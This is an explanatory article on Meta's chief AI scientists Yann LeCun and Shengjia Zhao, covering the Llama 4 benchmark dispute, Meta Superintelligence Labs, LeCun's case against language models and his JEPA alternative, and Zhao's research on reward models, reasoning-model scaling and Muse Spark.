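# Meta's chief AI scientists: Yann LeCun and Shengjia Zhao

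## How the post of chief scientist passed from LeCun to Zhao

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the highest honour in computer science, for foundational work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks used in nearly all present-day AI. He spent twelve years at Meta, the last seven as its chief AI scientist. Shengjia Zhao joined OpenAI in 2022, helped build ChatGPT and GPT-4, and moved to Meta in June 2025. A month later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named him chief scientist of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). LeCun left at the end of that year to found AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence), because he thinks the kind of system MSL builds will never reach human-level AI.

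That kind of system is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. The network is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. The first and largest stage of its training is pretraining. The model works through an enormous body of writing and computer code, and at each point it gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the fragment that really came next would have received a higher probability. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right fragment. The quantity −log *p* is zero when the model was certain and correct, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The model learns rules of grammar and facts of geography, without anyone supplying them, to the extent that they help it predict.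 Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software tools.

Superintelligence is a looser word. Most people in the field use it to mean AI that exceeds humans at most or all intellectual tasks, and VentureBeat, covering Zhao's appointment, called the term "nebulous". Meta also uses it in a milder sense that doesn't require exceeding human abilities. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced MSL's first language model, uses "personal superintelligence" to mean an assistant that can help anyone with the things that matter most to them. Zhao had the stronger sense in mind when he took the job. He wrote on Threads, Meta's short-message network, that he looked forward to "building asi", artificial superintelligence, and to "aligning it to empower people".

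### FAIR and the title

Facebook, now Meta, hired LeCun in 2013 to build an AI research organisation, as Briefly's *Why Yann LeCun left Meta* recounts. The organisation was named FAIR, which first stood for Facebook AI Research and now stands for Fundamental AI Research. Its researchers developed PyTorch, a programming library for building neural networks, and the first versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Much of their other work was far from any product. heise's *Confirmed* describes work at the Paris office on recognising whole sentences from brain activity, and a robot dog that moves around the office and is learning to help tidy up.

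In 2018 LeCun gave up the day-to-day management of FAIR and became chief AI scientist. Press accounts often count his time in both jobs as one. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) dates his time as chief AI scientist from 2013, and other outlets say he held the post for twelve years. In a LinkedIn post summarised in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, LeCun counts five years as founding director of FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist.

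The title of chief AI scientist gave LeCun less control than an outsider might suppose. Meta developed the later Llama models in a separate product organisation, GenAI, and LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with the language-model project after the original Llama. He therefore deserves little of the credit for Meta's later language models or the blame for Llama 4. In a Financial Times interview published around the turn of 2026, he said that the researchers had plenty of new ideas and "really cool stuff", but that the product teams passed these over for whatever was safe and proven. (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview.) Some of the title's value to Meta was prestige. heise remarked that LeCun's bluntness about the AI race had added to his reputation, and that it was good for Meta to be able to call him its chief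 scientist.

### Llama 4

Meta released the Llama 4 family in April 2025 and presented it as a major advance in handling images alongside text and working with very long inputs. Developers complained that the models performed poorly in real use and that quality varied between deployments. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark score is meaningful only if the tested model is the one released to the public and was not trained on the answers. Many outside testers who ran their own evaluations of Llama 4 could not match Meta's figures, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*.

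Some critics alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers. *Life After Llama* treats this charge as the background to Meta's later reorganisation. Others accused the company of testing specially optimised versions that it never released. Meta denied both accusations. An executive wrote on X of the training data claim, "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the Llama work, attributed the failed replications to differences between the cloud services running the models, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Insiders who spoke to the press blamed bugs and a hurried release.

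Months later, LeCun said that "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different versions of the two released models, Maverick and Scout, on different benchmarks to get better numbers. That contradicts Meta's denial about special versions. LeCun did not say that the models had been trained on the answers, which Meta had also denied.

LeCun may not be a fully reliable source on this, since by his own account he had no real part in Llama 4, and he was leaving on poor terms when he spoke. But he was a senior insider, and his account fits what outside testers had found within days of the release. Differences between cloud services may well explain some of the uneven quality, but they cannot explain why a company would choose a different model for each test. It seems fair to treat the switching of versions as established and the contaminated training data as an allegation.

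LeCun said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. Zuckerberg put it more mildly on a podcast in October 2026, saying that the company had been unhappy with its "trajectory" at the time of Llama 4 and that he had been ready to put together a new team.

### Wang and the new lab

Zuckerberg turned to Alexandr Wang, then in his late twenties, who had co-founded Scale AI, which prepares and labels data for AI developers. In *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Witman (2026) retells the story as the two men told it on that podcast. In April 2025, soon after the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg sent Wang a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent a long memo in which he said that, in Zuckerberg's position, he would rely on a few exceptional people and be willing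 to start again from nothing.

The deal followed within five or six weeks, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese version of another interview with Wang. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang joined Meta in June as its first chief AI officer. He, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and others also helped Zuckerberg write a memo on "personal superintelligence", which Wang describes as MSL's founding vision.

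Meta then recruited researchers, and VentureBeat cites reports of pay packages worth $100 million to $300 million over four years for the most sought-after. In about two months, Meta hired more than a dozen people from OpenAI alone, including Zhao.

By late August 2025, the name MSL covered all of Meta's AI group, which the company had just split into four teams. Murphy, Criddle and Hammond (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, a Financial Times article republished by Ars Technica, that this was the fourth overhaul in six months. Wang oversaw all four teams and ran one himself, the secretive TBD Lab, where most of the star recruits went to build new models. Friedman led products and applied research. TBD Lab stopped active work on a public release of Behemoth, the flagship Llama model, which had not performed as hoped. Al-Dahle received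 no team to lead. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, lost his oversight of generative AI because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg.

### Zhao's appointment

Zuckerberg announced Zhao's title on Threads on 25 July 2025. He wrote that Zhao had co-founded the lab and had been "our lead scientist from day one", and that Meta had decided to formalise the role now that recruiting was going well. According to VentureBeat's description of the announcement, Zhao's job is to lead the lab's scientific agenda alongside Zuckerberg and Wang.

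LeCun kept a chief scientist's title too. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he would stay on as chief scientist of FAIR and report to Wang (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). VentureBeat described FAIR as separate from the new lab, which may have been true of the research, but the two now had the same boss. The overlap in titles confused even careful reporters. Murphy and her colleagues wrote that Meta had given Zhao the title of "chief AI scientist", and later in the same article that LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, "has remained in the role". In July 2025 Meta created a second post for Zhao rather than giving him LeCun's. The new post was attached to the work Meta was now spending its money on, and the older one mattered less as a result.

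Sources also disagree about whom Zhao reported to. Wagner writes that he reported to Wang, while The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs* describes him as reporting to Zuckerberg and working with Wang. Neither cites a source for this. Wagner's version seems more likely, because Wang was in charge of all of Meta's AI work and, according to Huxiu's summary of the October 2026 interview, had more than two hundred researchers reporting directly to him. The Decoder could easily have drawn its version from an announcement that Zhao would set the agenda alongside both men.

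According to Murphy and colleagues, Zhao threatened to quit within days of joining Meta and signed employment papers to return to OpenAI. Meta made him chief scientist shortly afterwards. They cite four unnamed people familiar with the matter and credit Wired with first reporting the threatened departure. The article includes no comment from Zhao. Meta complained of outside interest in every detail of its AI efforts, "no matter how inconsequential or mundane". A spokesperson repeated that Zhao had been scientific lead from the outset and that the company had waited for the team to be in place before formalising his title.

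Meta did not deny this in its reply, since Zhao could have been the lead scientist from the first day and still have secured the formal title by preparing to leave. Wagner also reports that the company had been looking for a chief scientist for the group for months, which is slightly at odds with Meta's version. Four sources are a reasonable basis for believing that Zhao signed the papers. That Meta gave him the title because he signed them is a natural inference from the order of events, but still an inference. Avi Verma, another researcher recruited from OpenAI, also wavered. He went through Meta's onboarding process but never turned up for his first day.

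### LeCun's departure

LeCun had previously reported to Cox, but from the summer of 2025 he reported to Wang, who was less than half his age, had built a successful business and had no background in research. In August, one person told the Financial Times that Meta was considering cuts to the AI group. In October, Meta eliminated about 600 jobs across its AI units, including FAIR, but none at TBD Lab.

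On 11 November the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave within months. Smith (2025) covered the report the same day in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*. LeCun confirmed his departure on 19 November. He wrote that an independent company was better suited to the research he wanted to pursue, because it would have uses in many parts of the economy, some of which overlapped with Meta's commercial interests and many of which did not. Meta would be a partner of the new company. He thanked Zuckerberg, Cox and two other executives for their support, and called the creation of FAIR his proudest non-technical achievement.

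The Decoder collected several less friendly explanations from others. Bloomberg reported that he had struggled to find money for fundamental research while billions went to new projects and star recruits. The Decoder also cited tighter controls on what FAIR researchers could publish and political differences with Zuckerberg, who supported parts of the Trump administration's economic policy while LeCun criticised the administration. Insiders also said that he had considered leaving in mid-2025, when the restructuring reduced his team's influence. If they are right, he had thought of leaving before the October cuts.

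By the time of the Financial Times interview, LeCun was no longer diplomatic. He called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". He granted that Wang learns fast and knows what he doesn't know, but said Wang had no experience of research or of what would attract or repel a researcher. He said of the reporting line, "You don't tell a researcher what to do." He described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". He also said that staying had become "politically difficult", and that some people at the company, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop telling the world that language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

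Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) interpreted the outburst as a disagreement about the future of AI more than a personal quarrel. That is probably right but incomplete, because LeCun had held much the same view of language models since the early days of ChatGPT and had stayed at Meta. His standing there changed in 2025, when he got a new superior and the company shifted its money and attention to a programme he thought mistaken.

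### The posts at the end of 2026

LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs. He left the job of chief executive to Alex LeBrun because he considers himself "too disorganized for this, and also too old". At Meta, Wang was still chief AI officer in October 2026.

Zhao still appears to be chief scientist of MSL, but the evidence is thin. The latest account that places him in the post is *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, a summary on the minor website BestHub, written after the release of Muse Spark in April 2026. It describes Zhao as setting the scientific agenda and Daniel Gross as being in charge of computing infrastructure.

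In June 2026 Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and one of the most cited researchers in computer security, joined MSL as vice president of AI research, not as chief scientist. The headline of Hale (2026), *'The goal is not to replace humans'*, called her Meta's new "AI research chief". She reported to Friedman and was to strengthen the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. She brought the team of Virtue AI, the security company she had co-founded, including her fellow founders Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo.

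The arrangement lasted little more than three months. On 2 October 2026, Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Gold (2026), for *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the company was letting go the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. He blamed clashing work styles and said that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Taken at face value, his statement includes Song. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026), a Korean account of the dismissals, lists her among the June arrivals but does not specifically report that she has left.

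## LeCun's case against language models, and his alternative

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. He told a Paris conference in July 2026 that they handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has given several reasons over the years: small errors pile up as a model writes, text carries too little data, and people never write down most of what they know about the physical world. These arguments are independent, and some have held up much better than others.

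### Errors that compound

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 0.01, that probability is about 37% for an answer of 100 tokens and about 0.7% for one of 500. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

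The worry had some experimental support. In training, a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulated with length in models of the GPT-2 era, and suggested this was one reason they began repeating themselves.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. LeCun stated neither assumption at Harvard. The slides of LeCun (2025), *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, show that by September 2025 he had added the words "assuming independence of errors", though he still called the models doomed. The formula does not appear in LeCun (2026), *World Models*, the slides of his April 2026 lecture at Brown University.

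Token errors are not independent, but their dependence does not always help the models. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens do not all carry the same risk of error, citing a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If an answer of *n* tokens contains *k* of these key tokens with error rate *e*₁, and the rest have a much lower rate *e*₂, the answer is correct with probability (1 − *e*₁)^*k* × (1 − *e*₂)^(*n* − *k*).

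This helps less than it seems to. If a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens, and all the errors from the original 1% rate fall on those 45, each key token goes wrong about 11% of the time. The chance of a correct answer is then about 0.5%, slightly worse than before. The decay slows only if *k* grows more slowly than *n*, so that a text ten times as long has far fewer than ten times as many key tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues think *k* does grow more slowly, but they concede that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

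*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test that gave models all the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones, and making the models larger did not fix this. LeCun's formula may therefore overestimate the accuracy of a model that answers straight away.

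The assumption of no recovery matters more. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a probability *r* of getting back on track at each later token. The chance that it is on track then settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.05, this is 83%, whether the text runs to 500 tokens or 50,000. The chance goes to zero only if *r* is zero.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, make *r* greater than zero. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats a model's inability to roll back an early error as a structural weakness. A model cannot take back tokens it has written, but it can write that its last step was wrong and try another, and a mistake in the working does no harm if the final answer is right. In the experiments of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, letting models think first reduced the effect of earlier mistakes and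 allowed them to complete much longer tasks.

Taking a majority vote among several attempts also helps, because reasoning errors tend to differ between attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. Voting does little when the model lacks a fact, because the model then gives much the same wrong answer every time.

### The four-year-old's data

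LeCun's second argument compares the text a model learns from with what a child has seen by age four. His figures have changed a good deal.

| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
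| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Total seen by the child | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's data ÷ text | about 50 | about 1.2 |

By LeCun's estimates, the child has now seen only about a fifth more data than a language model, down from fifty times as much. The gap shrank partly because models now train on more text, but mainly because he cut his estimate of the optic nerve's data rate tenfold. He still concludes that the child has seen more data, but the inputs are so uncertain that it would be safer to treat the two amounts as roughly equal.

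A bigger difficulty is that a count of raw bytes doesn't measure information. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, whereas a writer has already picked out what seemed worth recording. LeCun's own design rests on much the same observation. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond as details that a good model should ignore. A large part of the child's 10¹⁴ bytes must be such detail. People blind from birth also grow up with ordinary human intelligence, although they have touch, hearing and the ability to act.

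A reasonable reply is that redundancy lets a system learn by prediction, since nothing can predict pure noise, and that a video of falling objects may teach something about gravity that a sentence does not. But this makes the argument about the kind of data rather than the amount. V-JEPA 2, the video model that LeCun's group at FAIR released in 2025, trained on more than a million hours of video. That is over sixty times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, but the model doesn't understand the world as well as a four-year-old does.

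### What text leaves out

LeCun's strongest argument concerns physical skill. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, a 10-year-old can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher without training, and a house cat can plan complicated movements. None of them learned these skills by reading. The examples fit a general pattern called Moravec's paradox, in which tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa.

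LeCun thinks the obvious remedy, training the same kind of model on video, fails because no one can list every possible next frame, whereas a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A network that has to produce a single frame tends to average the possible ones, which produces a blur. Newer video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future, but they still have to fill in every detail, however irrelevant.

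LeCun also told his Brown audience that agents built on language models go straight from a situation to an action, with no way to predict the action's effects. That fairly describes a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model can write out the likely results of several actions and compare them before choosing one, but it does this in words and may get the physics wrong.

Other researchers agree with LeCun that AI needs a world model, meaning a learned model of how the state of the world will change, but don't accept the rest of his argument. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) proposes a rival design, PAN, that keeps a language model at its core and trains by generating data. So language models could still be part of the solution even if text alone is not enough.

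### The 2022 design

LeCun published his alternative in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, in what he called a position paper. He said almost all of its ideas had been around in some form. The paper centres on the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

A neural network called an encoder turns an observation *x* into a list of numbers, called a representation. If *x* is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road, the representation might include the car's position, direction and speed, but leave out the trees. A second encoder does the same for *y*, what happens next. A predictor then estimates the representation of *y* from that of *x*. An additional variable *z* represents what *x* doesn't determine, such as whether the car will turn left or right. Training reduces the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one, so the model doesn't have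 to predict how the trees will look.

The network can meet this training target without learning anything. If both encoders give the same output for every input, the prediction is always perfect. LeCun calls this collapse. One method he favours, VICReg, penalises the network when any number in the representation varies too little across a batch of examples. It also penalises correlation between the numbers, since two correlated numbers partly store the same information. The designer also has to limit how much information *z* can hold, because otherwise it could contain the answer.

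Other JEPAs, including V-JEPA 2, take the target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly. LeCun admitted in 2024 that "we don't completely understand why it works!"

To act, the system plans:

1. It encodes the present situation.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions, and the predictor works out the representation that would follow each one.
3. A cost function gives every predicted state a number, which is low when the state is close to the goal.
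4. The system searches for a sequence with a lower total cost.
5. It carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

Engineers have long used this procedure, called model-predictive control, with models they wrote by hand. LeCun's version learns the model from data. He keeps part of the cost function fixed and also relies on that part for safety.

A long task needs planning at several levels. To get from an office in New York to Paris, for example, a person first decides to go to the airport, then to find a taxi, then to stand up. In the 2022 paper, LeCun proposed handling this with a stack of JEPAs working at different time scales, but said it was an open question whether anyone could train such a stack from video. He called the configurator, which would break a task into subgoals, the "most mysterious" part and did not specify how it would work.

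### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues published the fullest test of the design so far, *V-JEPA 2*, in June 2025. They trained an encoder of about a billion parameters by hiding patches of video and having the network predict their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. They used no labels for the task or for whether the robot had succeeded.

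The researchers installed the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Given a photograph of the goal, the model searched for movements whose predicted result came closest to it. Each task had ten trials per laboratory. The model reached a target position every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials.

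A second comparison, with Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, bears more directly on LeCun's view of generative models. The group gave Cosmos the same job in one of the laboratories. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This is good evidence that predicting representations makes planning faster, though the group had to adapt Cosmos and said no one had previously reported using it to control a robot.

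The success rates are rough estimates, since 80% success in twenty trials is compatible with a true rate from just under 60% to just over 90%. Oddly, the model did worse at only grasping the box (25%) than at grasping it and then putting it somewhere. The extra photographs in the longer task may explain this, or it may partly be chance.

The main limitation is that the system needs those photographs. For pick-and-place, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, and the system switched between them on a fixed timetable, so people were doing the job of LeCun's missing configurator. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The model's predictions became less accurate further into the future because each one builds on the last, so LeCun's alternative has compounding errors too. The system handles them by observing the world again after every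 movement, much as a language model can handle its errors by running its code and reading the error message.

### Research in 2026 and AMI Labs

Probably the most important JEPA paper of 2026 is *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, a theoretical study by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026). It examines a version of JEPA that prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution, equally wide in every direction. A scene might be fully described by a few hidden quantities, such as the position and speed of a ball, which a camera turns into pixels in some complicated way. Klindt and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of such worlds, the representation recovers the hidden quantities up to a linear transformation.

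This matters for planning because a network could predict well while scrambling the quantities a planner needs. The proof requires the hidden quantities to follow the same statistical rules throughout, with random noise added at each step. A glass shattering or a person changing their mind does not obviously meet these conditions. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) concluded that the late-May papers from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA target but showed that current models remain brittle.

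Practical work has continued on a small scale. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, uses the same bell-shaped rule to train a world model for planning. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* suggests this approach could make such systems much cheaper to build if the results hold at larger scales. In a set of teaching examples listed by Mila, the Quebec AI institute, planning a route between two simulated rooms succeeded 97% of the time. The task is simple, but the tests also confirmed that each safeguard against collapse was necessary.

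AMI Labs, based in Paris, is meant to take this further. In February, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) reported that the company was discussing a $500 million round at a $3.5 billion valuation. The seed round in March raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times. Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup* lists Nvidia, Toyota, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm among the backers.

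The company's first targets are healthcare, robotics, wearable devices and industrial automation. LeCun likes to use the example of a jet engine, which has more than a thousand sensors and for which a chatbot would not be useful. He hopes to have applications for aircraft engines, cars and robots in three to five years. In the long run, he wants AMI Labs to be the main supplier of intelligent systems of every kind.

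AMI Labs promised to publish research and open-source tools alongside its products. But ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article from September, names AMI Labs as the leading example of secrecy among such companies. Outsiders therefore have to judge the approach mainly by its papers.

### The predictions and the results of 2026

The Harvard slides of March 2024 contain some of LeCun's most testable claims. LeCun listed things that language models were "not good for", including:

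- reasoning, planning and mathematics
- using tools such as search engines and calculators
- producing factual and consistent answers.

Some of this criticism described the models of the time. But LeCun blamed their architecture, which uses a fixed amount of computation for each token, and said that such models "can not approach human-level intelligence".

LeCun was wrong about tools, since assistants built on language models now routinely search the web and run code. He was also wrong about mathematics, and by April 2026 he was asking why AI could "write code, pass the bar exam and win IMO" (the International Mathematical Olympiad) but not clear a table. By the end of that year, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and it wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

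Reasoning models don't seem to be the "major redesign" LeCun asked for, though a defender could say they are. They still write one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each, but they can write as many tokens as the problem needs.

His claim about facts has held up better. Models still produce false statements that sound confident, and the results on voting suggest that more attempts won't supply facts missing from the model.

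LeCun explains the successes by saying that mathematics and code consist of discrete symbols, where predicting the next item works. He had already written in his 2024 slides that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. But he also listed mathematics among the weaknesses in those slides, so the distinction did not lead him to expect what happened. An explanation that fits at least as well is that a computer can check a proof or a program quickly and with few resources, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. A robot's attempts at physical tasks take longer and can break things.

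The new theorems also raise a difficulty for LeCun's definition of intelligence as the ability to solve new problems with little or no prior training. The models had a great deal of training, but it could not have included solutions to problems that nobody had solved, and it is hard to see what would count as a new problem if those do not.

### Robots and the house cat

LeCun says current robots don't come anywhere close to a cat in dealing with the physical world. He asks where his domestic robot is, and his "Level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but they fall short of Level 5 because they only operate within set service areas. His point looks even stronger for domestic robots. In the best documented robot result from his own programme, an arm moves a cup across a table four times out of five, with people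 supplying pictures of the steps.

More people also agree with him now. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who find language models too limited. Their interest shows that the problem is real, but not that JEPA solves it.

The weakness of robots counts against every existing method, including LeCun's. A JEPA system would support his view over the alternatives if it learned household tasks that robots built on language models could not. V-JEPA 2 outperformed Octo, but this is only slight support, since Octo dates from 2024 and was never the strongest system a rival could build. Becher quotes Alex LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, as estimating that the company would need "about one year" to produce the first technology usable in a product, which would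 mean early 2027.

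## Zhao's research and the scaling programme at Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zhao has worked on generative models, the kind LeCun wants to replace, since his time at Stanford. These models learn to produce new data resembling their training data. He also studied calibration there. In a well-calibrated model, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

### Differences that change a decision

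In *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making* (2022), Zhao, Sinha and colleagues proposed a way to judge whether two sets of data differ in ways that affect a decision. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

A probability distribution gives the likelihood of each possible outcome. Many standard measures of the distance between two distributions, *p* and *q*, compare these likelihoods directly, and so they register differences that nobody has a reason to care about. Zhao and colleagues start from a decision instead. Let ℓ(*x*, *a*) be the loss from having chosen action *a* when the outcome turns out to be *x*. The best average loss that a single choice can achieve under *p* is

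H(*p*) = minimum over *a* of E[ℓ(*X*, *a*)], with *X* drawn from *p*,

and the simplest version of their measure is

D(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½(H(*p*) + H(*q*)).

The first term is the loss when the decision-maker must make one choice for an even mixture of the two distributions. The second is the average loss when the decision-maker can choose separately for each. D is therefore the extra loss from having to make the same choice for both.

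Suppose a baker must choose how many loaves to bake each day, and the loss is the square of the difference between that number and demand. Demand averages 100 loaves in summer and 140 in winter, with a variance of 400 in both seasons. If the baker sets a number for each season, the average loss is 400. The best single number for the whole year is 120, which is 20 away from each season's average, so the loss rises to 400 + 20² = 800 and D is 400. Now suppose winter demand also averages 100 but varies more from day to day. The best number is then 100 all year and D is zero, even though the two distributions differ.

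If the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the right answer, as in language model pretraining, D becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which statisticians already used.

The group used the idea to test whether two samples come from the same source. They computed the divergence, then repeatedly swapped items between the samples at random and recomputed it each time. If the original value was among the top 5%, they concluded that the sources differed. On several benchmarks, this detected real differences more often than competing methods. The group also used the divergence on income data to find which facts about a person best predict earnings. The top five included race and age when mistakes about high earners counted for more, and marital status when mistakes about low earners counted for more.

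*R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy* (2023) objects that the method can overfit. The method looks for the best choice on each sample separately, and with little data that choice may reflect chance features of the sample. The paper instead proposes finding one choice on the pooled data and comparing how well it does on each part. Zhao and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem and made the mixed sample the same size as the other two, so that the bias would be similar in each. Overfitting might still make their test miss real differences, but the random swapping limits false alarms however poor the estimate is.

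### His work at OpenAI

VentureBeat calls Zhao a "co-creator" of GPT-4, and Meta has used the same word. OpenAI's published credits are more precise.

Zhao is twelfth in the list of more than eighty people OpenAI thanked for ChatGPT. He was probably one of a core group of twelve, because the third to twelfth names are in alphabetical order by first name, ending with Shengjia, and that order stops after his name.

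For GPT-4, Zhao led the work on the reward model and contributed to the flagship training runs and the evaluations. A reward model is a second network that scores a language model's answers. To build one for ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same message, then trained the network to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning (RL) to adjust the language model towards answers that scored well. The reward model works much like the cost function in LeCun's design, except that rewards are maximised and costs are minimised. The main difference is that LeCun's system would use its cost function while planning each action, whereas ChatGPT's reward model was used during training.

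This training made GPT-4 much better at rejecting common misconceptions but worsened its calibration, a subject Zhao had studied at Stanford. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after the RL stage.

Zhao also worked on synthetic data, which is training data generated by models. OpenAI lists him among 21 "foundational contributors" to o1, its September 2024 reasoning model, but not among the project's seven leaders. Calling him a "co-creator" is fair if it means he was one of the one or two dozen people who did the central work, but it could mislead readers who imagine two or three inventors.

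### The "new scaling paradigm"

When Zuckerberg announced Zhao's appointment, he credited him with pioneering a "new scaling paradigm". He almost certainly meant the method behind o1.

Until then, developers had improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more data. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described two other ways to improve accuracy with more computing power. Developers could run RL for longer on problems that the model works through step by step, or let the finished model think for longer before answering. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, accuracy rose smoothly with both. OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

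GPT-4o, which answered without such reasoning, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. A version trained further for programming competitions reached the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored above the gold-medal threshold.

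OpenAI credits RL with teaching o1 to recover from its mistakes, an ability that LeCun's formula for compounding errors doesn't account for. But the gains varied by task. People preferred o1-preview, the early release, to GPT-4o by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. This is consistent with the method working best where a computer can check the answer.

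OpenAI (2025) reported the same relation between RL compute and performance for o3, a successor to o1. Zhao moved to Meta two months later.

### Muse Spark

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, after nine months of rebuilding Meta's training methods. Meta organised its account of the model around three ways of scaling: pretraining, RL and test-time reasoning. OpenAI's o1 introduced the last two. Meta's account does not name the researchers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the method is Zhao's own, but the method is very close to his work at OpenAI.

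For pretraining, the lab trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law to their results, which is a curve, typically a power law, that relates training compute to performance. Researchers can use it to compare training recipes and estimate a large model's performance before training it. Meta concluded that its new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune describes the larger plan as a "scaling ladder", in which Meta has to confirm the method on each generation of models before training a bigger one.

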